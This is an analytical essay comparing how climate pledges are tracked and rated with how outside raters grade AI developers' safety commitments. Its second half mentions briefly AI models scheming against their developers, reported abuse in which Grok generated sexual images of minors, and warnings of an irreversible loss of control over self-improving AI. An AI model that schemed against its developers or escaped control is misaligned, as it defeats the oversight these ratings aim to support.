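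In Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* (November 2025), Niklas Höhne of NewClimate Institute said that projected warming by 2100 under current policies had fallen from 3.6°C in the 2015 projection to about 2.6°C in the latest one. He concluded that "the Paris Agreement works" and credited it with investment, innovation and reforms that would not otherwise have happened.

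The estimate has since gone back up to 2.7°C, so the net fall is about 0.9°C. Some of that must come from changes in method. Höhne did not estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall.

Almost none of the 0.9°C drop in projected warming reflects emissions that the world has already avoided. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 GtCO2, the drop corresponds to about 2,000 GtCO2. If emissions in 2025 were 6 GtCO2 lower than analysts had expected in 2015, and this difference had grown steadily over the decade, the world would have avoided about 30 GtCO2 so far, or 1.5 per cent of the total. The rest is emissions that analysts used to expect after 2025 but no longer do. Actual emissions are higher now than in 2016.

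Cheaper solar and wind power probably explain a large part of the change in expectations. Clean sources met all the growth in global electricity demand in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker. Climate policy is partly responsible for the lower prices, because subsidies created the market in which manufacturers, above all in China, learned to make solar panels cheaply. But Germany introduced its main subsidy law in 2000, fifteen years before the Paris conference. Cheap panels also make strict climate laws easier to pass, and those laws lower prices further, so an analyst could not fully separate the effects of prices and policies even with perfect data.

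Slower economic growth lowers projected emissions even without any climate policy. If analysts in 2015 expected the world economy to grow by 3.5 per cent a year and later cut the forecast to 3 per cent, projected emissions in 2050 would be 16 per cent lower, assuming the same emissions per dollar. These growth rates are only an illustration, but growth has slowed since 2015 in China, the largest emitter.

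The tracker could get closer to an answer by running its current model with 2015 policies but today's prices and growth forecasts. The difference between that result and 2.7°C would show roughly what newer policies have achieved, apart from their effect on prices. It still wouldn't show how many of those policies governments adopted because of the Paris Agreement, let alone because of tracking.

The timing also suggests that regular review doesn't deserve much of the credit. The tracker now puts its current-policies estimate at 2.6°C for 2021–2024, so the fall had essentially ended before the first global stocktake in 2023. Governments then completed the first full round of the ratchet by setting targets for 2035, but the estimate for their targets stayed at 2.6°C. In Dubai the parties had also asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets, but two years later almost none of the 40 governments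 the tracker analysed had done so.

The tracker says climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with progress in some places cancelling out setbacks in others. Brazil, for instance, cut deforestation in the Amazon by 31 per cent in 2024, while the United States, Canada and New Zealand rolled back policies. A flat global estimate therefore doesn't rule out an effect of tracking in particular countries.

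### The choice of a pre-Paris baseline

The UN climate secretariat's assessment is more favourable than the tracker's. In its November 2025 update, the secretariat compared the pledges, which would put 2035 emissions about 12 per cent below 2019 levels, with pre-Paris Agreement projections of a 20 to 48 per cent increase. On a 2019 base of 55.6 GtCO2e, that is 48.9 GtCO2e instead of 67 to 82, so the pledges appear to have lowered projected 2035 emissions by 18 to 33 GtCO2e.

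According to a footnote, the pre-Paris range comes from the highest three of a set of scenarios used by the IPCC, all of which assume no climate policy or very moderate policy. The highest, SSP5-8.5, describes a world that burns fossil fuels on a huge scale. Modellers write such scenarios to explore what could happen, and a range made only from the top three is a poor guide to what people expected in 2015, when many countries already had climate policies. The comparison also measures pledges against a world with hardly any climate policy, so it credits governments with cuts they have promised but not made.

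Höhne's 3.6°C is a better baseline, because the tracker estimated the effect of the policies then in place and has estimated the same thing since. But neither baseline shows what would have happened without the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, point out that nobody can ever observe that, so they ran the same negotiation in a laboratory with and without a review.

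### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the five players. The black chips represented cheap emission cuts and the red chips expensive ones, though the instructions did not mention climate change.

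If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer out of its 100, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this "catastrophe" fell in a straight line:

Chance of catastrophe = (100 − chips contributed) ÷ 50

Above that threshold, contributing one more red chip cost a player €1. It paid every player €0.05 and lowered everyone's risk of losing €20 by 2 percentage points, which was worth another €0.40 to each. The group gained €2.25 in total, but the contributor got only €0.45 of that, so selfish players would keep their red chips. If everyone did so, each would end up with €14.50, compared with €24 if everyone contributed everything.

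Each group chose a collective target, then the players announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. The grading came after the pledges in one version, between the two contribution stages in another, and at the end in the third. A fourth version had no grading. Grades did not affect the payout.

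Players proposed higher group targets and pledged more when they expected to be graded, but their contributions hardly changed in two of the three versions with grading. The proposed targets averaged 79 chips without grading and about 13 chips more when grading came right after the pledges or at the very end. Contributions rose most when grading came at the end, by 19 per cent, which lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. That improvement would be valuable if real, but it may be due to chance. Only ten groups played each of the two versions compared, and a difference that large would turn up about one time in nine even if grading had no effect.

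The effect was weaker on contributions than on pledges. In the study's estimates, a group target 13 chips higher, or 2.6 chips per player, was associated with each player pledging about 2.7 more chips. A pledge that much higher was associated with contributing only about 0.8 more chips. Players also contributed more when they expected others to, and high pledges raised those expectations. Still, some players who pledged a lot gave very little.

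Free riders reduced group contributions the most. Six of the 39 groups contributed 50 chips or fewer, and on average 1.7 of their five members gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. In the eleven most successful groups, the average was 0.09. When other players saw someone holding back, they cut their own second contributions. Grading had little effect on the free riders' behaviour.

The players also graded themselves about one grade better than their peers graded them. When grading came at the end, they gave themselves 2.4 and their peers gave them 3.6, where lower is better. The Paris Agreement relies on similar self-assessment when each government explains why its pledge is fair and ambitious.

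The game left out voters, journalists and courts, any of which might increase the pressure from a bad grade. But it also made review unusually easy, because everyone pledged in the same chips and could see exactly what the others gave. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that review does no harm but needs other measures alongside it, such as trade arrangements or agreements on individual gases.

### Criticism of missed pledges and of weak ones

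Voters are the main actors missing from the game. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, reports four survey experiments with American adults, three in 2018 and one in January 2021. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future US government that joins the Paris Agreement and pledges to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. The researchers randomly varied what the government then did. Half the participants also read that many countries had said the US should be ashamed of itself.

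| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5%, short of its pledge | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from abroad, a government that did a fifth of what it had promised got most of the approval it would have earned for doing all of it, and full compliance added only 9 points. When other countries criticised the government only for falling short, full compliance added about 30 points, giving the government a much stronger political reason to comply.

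Criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. When the government apologised and promised to do more, the overall loss shrank from 22 points to 8. When it instead told other countries not to meddle, the loss was still 16 points. Whether the critics were American allies made little difference.

Some researchers worry that foreign criticism makes people support their government more. Tingley and Tomz found little sign of this, apart from a 5-point rise in approval among Republicans when foreigners criticised a government that had kept its pledge. New Security Beat reports that in a Brazilian study, the vast majority of strong nationalists rejected foreign climate criticism but did not want their country to respond by doubling down.

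These are probably upper estimates of what a tracker can achieve. Every participant in the criticism group read about the criticism, while few voters see a country's climate rating. The participants also judged an imaginary government on one issue, whereas real voters weigh climate policy against prices, jobs and other issues. But the experiment shows that criticism can work through public opinion. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, adds that a voluntary commitment can itself raise support. Americans were much more willing to back emission controls in scenarios where their government had joined the agreement.

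The last row of the table matters most for the ratings, because a rater that calls a pledge inadequate makes the same kind of criticism. In that row, foreign countries criticised the government for doing "so little" even though it had kept its promise, and approval fell by only 3 points. On this evidence, shaming gives a government a strong reason to keep its pledge but very little reason to make a stronger one.

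### How scrutiny can lower a pledge

If the public punishes a broken promise far more than a modest one, a cautious government will promise less. People who write pledges describe this temptation in *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* (Fransen and Meckling, 2026), which draws on interviews with 40 policymakers and experts, including ministers and heads of delegation, who had worked on the pledges of 16 countries.

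Most of the strategic motives that interviewees described concerned other countries. Some governments wanted to attract climate finance, some to set an example for bigger emitters, and others to gain status. A British interviewee recalled that the UK's pledge was its first real showing on climate after Brexit and had to be a statement of intent. All of these motives, along with the wish to spur action at home, led governments to pledge more.

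Concern for credibility led governments to set lower targets. One interviewee worried that other countries would hold the government to a target without understanding that it had been a stretch. Another, from a one-party state, said the leadership expected to still be in power when the target fell due, so it had to be sure of meeting it. By contrast, an interviewee from a democracy described a president who expected no consequences if a 2030 target was missed, because someone else would be in office.

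Across the 16 countries, interviewees from less democratic countries and from the largest emitters put more weight on credibility. Outside monitors also watch these countries most closely, and Fransen and Meckling name the Climate Action Tracker and UNEP's Emissions Gap Report among those monitors. Sixteen countries are too few to establish a general rule, and officials may describe their motives too favorably. But the interviews provide a plausible reason why close scrutiny could lead the biggest emitters to pledge less than they could achieve.

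India's 2035 pledge, which requires less than the tracker expects existing policies to achieve, would fit this explanation, since a government that cared more about never missing a target than about its rating would choose an easy one. But a government might also choose an easy target to keep a strong position in negotiations over finance, so the target alone isn't enough to establish the motive.

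The tracker rates policies and targets separately, which partly solves this problem because a government can't improve its target rating by pledging only what it already planned to do. But this works only if someone cares about the target rating, and voters in the American experiment mostly didn't, at least once the government had kept its pledge.

### Where experts expect shaming to work

Climate negotiators are more optimistic than the laboratory results suggest. Dannenberg, who co-wrote the chip game study, later surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences, with David Victor and others. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 per cent supported comparing countries' efforts in this way, and 57 per cent expected it to affect their own country's climate performance substantially.

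Those who expected the largest effect tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, a worried public and ambitious pledges, especially in Europe. They expected less in the United States and least in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China. If they are right, shaming would mainly keep willing governments from backsliding, which is useful when energy prices jump, but would do little to influence the emitters that most need to change.

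This seems to conflict with the finding that less democratic governments worry more about their credibility. The two are consistent if those governments protect their credibility by making promises they are sure to keep. Scrutiny would then affect their pledges but not their actions.

The survey records what insiders believe, not what governments did. People who have spent decades in the negotiations may overrate the process, but they may also know things about their own governments that outsiders can't measure. Legislative records offer some support. From 1990 to 2020, governments that international environmental groups criticised more often over climate were more likely to pass climate laws two years later. The link was stronger for countries that depended heavily on trade, but no stronger for democracies. However, a count of laws includes weak ones and doesn't measure emissions.

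The respondents wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN and the IPCC to do the naming. Emily Carlton, who co-wrote the study, replied that such bodies exist to help countries cooperate and don't publicly condemn them, and that campaign groups and the media are more effective at public condemnation. The Climate Action Tracker's analysts both do the calculations and criticise governments by name.

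A review puts pressure on a government only if someone, such as a journalist or an opposition party, uses it. Gupta and van Deursen (2025) warn in *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime* that official transparency reports can reveal politically important facts that nobody then uses to hold a government to account.

It is also hard to tell from a single case whether a rating influenced a government's decision. India's target rating improved after the government strengthened its 2030 target in 2022, but that is no evidence that India acted because of the earlier, worse rating. Stronger evidence would be a cabinet paper or minister's account citing the rating as a reason, or a comparison with similar countries that the tracker doesn't rate.

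### Ratings in other fields

Researchers have made such comparisons outside climate policy. The US State Department has graded governments' efforts against human trafficking in an annual report since 2001. In *Politics by number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime if the report included them, and also if it placed them on its "watch list". The rater was a superpower that could withhold aid from countries with the worst grades, although it rarely did.

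The World Bank had no mandate over national business regulation, but it gained influence over it by ranking countries on the ease of doing business. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that governments chose reforms strategically to improve their position. In a survey experiment, the ranking also changed how professional investors judged opportunities in a country. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced in 2006 that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010, and India's government set up an effort across several ministries to raise its rank.

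*The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019) attributes this influence mainly to repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their own reputation and their country's. The Climate Action Tracker also compares countries repeatedly, since it rates them on a common scale and updates the results. But a better rating brings less reward than a better place in the World Bank's ranking, which promised foreign investment. A government that moves from "Highly insufficient" to "Insufficient" can expect little beyond more favorable headlines.

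The reforms were also easier to make than cuts in emissions. A parliament can make trafficking a crime or abolish a business permit with a single vote. It can adopt a stronger climate pledge almost as easily, but cutting emissions means replacing power stations, boilers and vehicles over decades. The success of ratings in other fields therefore suggests that tracking will have some effect on climate pledges and laws, but it is much weaker evidence for an effect on emissions.

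Governments under pressure can also raise their score without improving what it measures. openDemocracy's *Why don't we know if anti-trafficking initiatives work?* recounts how the campaign group Empower documented Thai authorities rounding up a few hundred migrants, mostly young women, before each American trafficking report and deporting them as trafficking victims. The World Bank abandoned its Doing Business ranking in 2021 after reviews found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

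A country can also raise its climate rating without cutting emissions. India, for example, could move up a band by filing a stronger conditional target. It is therefore worth checking a country's coal use and emissions inventory before counting a higher rating as a success for tracking.

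## How outside raters grade AI developers' safety commitments

AI developers write most of their own safety commitments, much as governments write their own climate pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having outsiders test new models before release, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Nine more companies joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

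A rater can ask whether a company made a promise, whether it kept the promise, or whether keeping it would be enough for safety. The rater can answer the first question from a list of signatures. The second requires knowing what happens inside the company, and the third depends on how dangerous the technology is, which experts disagree about. Most raters mix these questions, so two scores for the same company often measure different things.

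### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Much of its money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The newest edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Elon Musk's xAI, which had answered before, did not respond.

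Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The grades run from F, worth 0, to A+, worth 4.3, and the institute averages them twice:

Domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

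Overall score = average of the six domain scores

The table compares the July 2026 scores with those in two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the summer 2025 edition and the winter edition published that December.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
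| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, crossing the grade boundary at 2.3. One reviewer can cause a drop of that size by marking a company a full letter lower than before in one of the six domains. If five reviewers grade that domain, the company's overall score falls by 1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or 0.033. The panel also gained a new member between the two editions. The lower grade is therefore no evidence that OpenAI became less careful. One passage of the 2026 edition still lists the company as a C+.

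xAI's fall is large enough to take more seriously. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous capabilities and said nobody had defined authority to act on its safety thresholds. They also cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale.

The Index covers all three questions about promises, but in different domains. Under Safety Frameworks, reviewers grade what a company has written. Under Risk Assessment, they grade the tests it has carried out, and stated intentions are not supposed to count. Some of the Governance grades depend on whether companies keep their promises. For example, reviewers rated the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably well but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

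The Existential Safety domain is the closest to a test of whether the promises would be enough. Reviewers consider whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+. One reviewer described Anthropic's plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

That judgement counts for only a sixth of the overall score. Anthropic's average includes a D+ for Existential Safety and a B+ for Information Sharing, which covers whether it publishes the standing instructions given to its models, among other things. If Existential Safety counted for half the total, Anthropic's score would fall from 2.66 to about 2.2, a C. Under equal weights, publishing those instructions and similar documents counts as much as having a plan to keep control of the technology.

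The reviewers' comments are often more useful than their grades. They found that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do harm. Almost no company had its safety evaluations reviewed by anyone truly independent. Some outside testers took payment from the developers whose models they tested.

### SaferAI's ratings

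SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only how well companies manage risk. Its analysts score companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0 per cent means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100 per cent means the company has carried it out in an exemplary way.

SaferAI's criteria cover how a company looks for risks, whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and who in the company is responsible. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than they had in October 2024.

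SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the companies have rewritten their frameworks since the 2025 edition. The 2025 scores are therefore more useful for understanding the rating method than for judging the companies today.

Its researchers described the method in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve frameworks between 8 and 35 per cent. They calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent, 17 points above the highest score, by adopting all the best practices already found in the twelve. Nearly half of the marks therefore depend on practices that no developer had adequately written down.

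Many of those practices come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI, for instance, wants companies to state the highest probability of a given harm they would accept. An aircraft maker can base such a number on records of engine failures, but nobody has comparable records for an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, so a developer's number might be little more than a guess. Even a guess would be useful, because outsiders could argue with it and check the company's later decisions against it.

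SaferAI's ratings show whether a company has made a safety commitment and how good that commitment is. They also partly assess whether the commitment would be enough, because the criteria describe what sound risk management requires. But they are weak evidence of whether the company keeps the commitment. A developer that published an excellent framework and ignored it could keep most of its score until someone found out.

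### Anthropic under two raters

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI published ratings on 17 July 2025, and both ranked Anthropic first. But the institute's panel gave it a C+, a passing grade in an American school, while SaferAI gave it 35 per cent, which would be a clear fail.

The ratings differ partly because they cover different things. SaferAI considered only risk management, while the panel also considered Anthropic's research, its governance and how its models do on safety benchmarks. The Index's Safety Frameworks domain allows a closer comparison, because the institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for it and only the grading is separate. The panel gave Anthropic's framework a C+ in December 2025, five months after SaferAI scored it at 35 per cent.

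Differences between the grading scales explain much of the remaining gap. SaferAI adds up marks for each criterion, so a company gets no marks for practices its framework omits. A reviewer who gives one letter grade for the whole domain can give more weight to the framework's strengths. The institute tells reviewers to use absolute standards, but reading nine companies' files in a row probably makes the best one seem a little more impressive.

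Because the raters share criteria and evidence, their agreement on first place is also weaker evidence than it seems, just as UNEP's agreement with the Climate Action Tracker is.

In July 2026 the panel raised its grade for Anthropic's framework to a B-. That is strange because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally a few months earlier. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The most likely explanation for the higher grade is that the new framework is more detailed and provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. Other reviewers may have thought these gains outweighed the loss. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the reviewer who objected marked Anthropic down.

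AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies in the same week. Its last update was in September 2025, but it is still useful for comparison because it published its scoring weights. The table ranks the five companies that all three raters covered.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.64) | 1st (35%) | 1st (27%) |
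| OpenAI | 2nd (2.10) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (1.76) | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) |
| xAI | 4th (1.23) | 5th (18%) | 5th (3%) |
| Meta | 5th (1.06) | 3rd (22%) | 4th (5%) |

Meta's position varies most between raters. SaferAI gave it 22 per cent for its written framework, slightly more than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Meta 1 per cent for assessing risks, against 29 per cent for Google DeepMind, and 28 per cent for helping safety research, against 56 per cent. On these scores, Meta had promised about as much as Google DeepMind but had done much less.

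AI Lab Watch gave risk assessment 27 per cent of the total weight and the prevention of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, 21 per cent. Readers can change these weights. If all seven categories had equal weight, the top three would stay in the same order, with Anthropic at 26 per cent, Google DeepMind at 20 and OpenAI at 15. Readers cannot run the same test on the indicators within a domain of the AI Safety Index, because each reviewer weights them privately.

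### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models produce it with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and Berkeley. It has 100 indicators worth one point each, on subjects from training data to how people use the finished model.

The team scored 13 companies for the newest edition, from December 2025. Seven wrote reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and the image company Midjourney, neither of which had written its own report, scored lowest, with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is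 on the decline* notes that these two companies share no information about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks.

The 2025 average was 18 points lower than the previous edition's, partly because the test was harder and the set of companies was different. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. The team also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and at least two of them lowered the average. Transparency probably did decline, as Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports, but the 18-point drop is a poor measure of how much.

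Companies had responded to the index more favourably at first. The best scores in the first edition, in 2023, were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team scored eight of the developers again the following year, and all eight improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Some of the improvement came from companies giving the researchers previously unpublished information, so being rated had a real effect. But improvement seems to have been easiest where companies had little to lose by disclosing the information.

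Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores narrow disclosures separately. Anthropic earned a point for naming the software that collects web pages for training and explaining how websites can opt out, but scored 0 on the next item, describing how user data goes into training. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic its best grade, a B+, for Information Sharing. The two results are consistent because the panel asked mainly about safety matters, such as how the company wants its models to behave and whether it reports serious incidents.

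The Transparency Index answers none of the three questions directly. It comes closest to testing whether companies keep their promises to publish information, such as the White House commitment to report on models' capabilities and limits. A developer that published a complete and honest account of a reckless project would score very well. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not mean that IBM is nearly three times as safe as a company that scores 35.

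### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether companies kept their word. The study broke the eight commitments of 2023 into specific actions and checked public documents for evidence that each of the 16 companies had taken them. Two of its four authors also lead the Transparency Index.

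The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. The company might guard its weights well without disclosing how, or it might be doing nothing. The scores don't distinguish these cases, so they are best read as the share of promises that companies have shown they kept. This is still a fair standard for a public promise, because a company can describe its security in general terms, or have an auditor confirm it, without helping thieves.

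The study also does not assess whether the commitments are enough to make a company's models safe, so a company that met all eight in full would score 100 per cent even if they were not. OpenAI scored 83 per cent in the study and got a C from the Future of Life Institute's panel, and both results could easily be correct.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging the frameworks, each graded from A to F. Some criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, others whether the company is likely to follow it, and the rest whether outsiders could tell. The rubric separates these questions more clearly than any of the published ratings do. The paper does not grade any company, but it suggests that others could apply the rubric through surveys, structured rounds of expert judgement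 or audits.

An audit would be the most informative, because an auditor with access to staff and records could check whether a company had followed its own rules. But it would require the company's consent, which none of the existing raters needs.

### Credit for disclosure

All of these raters rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers of AI products that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform.

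Critics can fairly object that companies get credit for paperwork. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published a safety framework, but both received a D- rather than an F in that domain, partly because they had signed other safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Two of the ten indicators for Information Sharing are harder to defend. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey at least produces new facts, such as whether a company's outside testers have financial ties to it. But a company that declines to sign the statement is disagreeing with the institute about policy rather than withholding information.

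The general reply to the objection is that secrecy about a dangerous technology is itself a failing, and that outsiders can correct only what they can see. This reply has some merit, particularly because disclosure can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside testing fitted with its internal use of a new model. Reviewers criticised it after it disclosed that the testers had finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. Its competitors may have done the same or worse. If raters did not penalise silence, companies would have a reason to disclose nothing.

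### Who does the grading

The choice of reviewers matters because experts disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is. The Future of Life Institute picks reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but they may still hold public positions on AI risk. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the seven reviewers, founded an organisation concerned with AI risk and initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

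A panel with these concerns will give lower grades to companies that don't share them. Mistral, the lowest scorer, lost marks because its leaders play down the most extreme risks. Reviewers who consider those risks far-fetched would probably have graded it higher, though they might still have objected to its poor results on ordinary safety benchmarks.

The institute defends its grading by saying that it averages several reviewers' grades, publishes the evidence they saw and gives them written standards. But in a domain with four reviewers, a single F among three Bs lowers the average from 3.0 to 2.25. The institute could address the worry about bias by publishing how far the reviewers disagreed, without naming them.

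Raters can also have ties to the companies they rate. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team finalised all scores before he started and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. These were sensible precautions. The problem will come up again, because AI companies want to hire people who understand them well enough to grade them.

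### Teaching companies to the test

A company can also use published criteria to decide what to write. It can add a paragraph on each of SaferAI's 65 practices, sign every voluntary code and answer every survey without delaying a product. Governments found similar shortcuts when the World Bank ranked them.

Raters have dealt with the risk of gaming in different ways. Stanford's team made its indicators stricter once companies had learned to meet the old ones. The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers set their own weights, which makes the grades hard to game but also hard to reproduce. AI Lab Watch instead published its weights, which both companies and critics could use. Published weights seem better for a score that people will argue about, provided that most of the marks are for things that are hard to fake, such as a test by an outside laboratory.

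A good rank can make a company seem safer than it is. All the main raters publish rankings, so one company can come first even if none is adequate. One of the institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which a company sells its product as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes of Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

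### A verdict without a score

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which gives a much simpler judgement: "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

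*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Center's three charges against Anthropic. The Center charged that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. It also charged that Anthropic weakened its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

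Readers can check these charges but can't derive the verdict from them, because the signatories set no criteria for a safe AI company and did not apply any to Anthropic's competitors. The charge about the framework would also apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that they too had weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as an industry-wide retreat. The signatories say they named only Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends, so their complaint is as much about misleading branding as about danger.

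The signatures are also hard to interpret. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, another signatory, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They are very unlikely to have the same objection to Anthropic. Some signatories also run or co-founded AI companies of their own.

Still, the statement has the advantage of being a direct judgment on whether Anthropic's conduct is good enough, whereas the AI Safety Index averages that question with five other domains. When the institute's reviewers considered that question separately, several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward recursive self-improvement and risking an irreversible loss of control. Readers who saw only those comments would be less surprised by the statement than readers who saw only that Anthropic had ranked first in the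 index.

Besides Tegmark, the signatories include the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, and David Krueger, who was on the grading panel. The panel had finished its work months earlier and ranked Anthropic first, which is evidence that the reviewers weren't biased against it. But Anthropic could now reasonably question whether someone who has publicly declared it unsafe should grade it again. The institute could keep Krueger on the panel and have others grade Anthropic. The Stanford team similarly kept Klyman away from its index after he joined Google.

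Anthropic does not seem to have answered the three charges one by one. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a spokesperson's general reply to the company's safety critics. The spokesperson said Anthropic has tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by getting companies to compete on safety. In September, after a researcher resigned in protest, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

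The September claim fits the ratings, since most raters rank Anthropic first. But the claim is about Anthropic's position among its competitors, which the signatories had not disputed.

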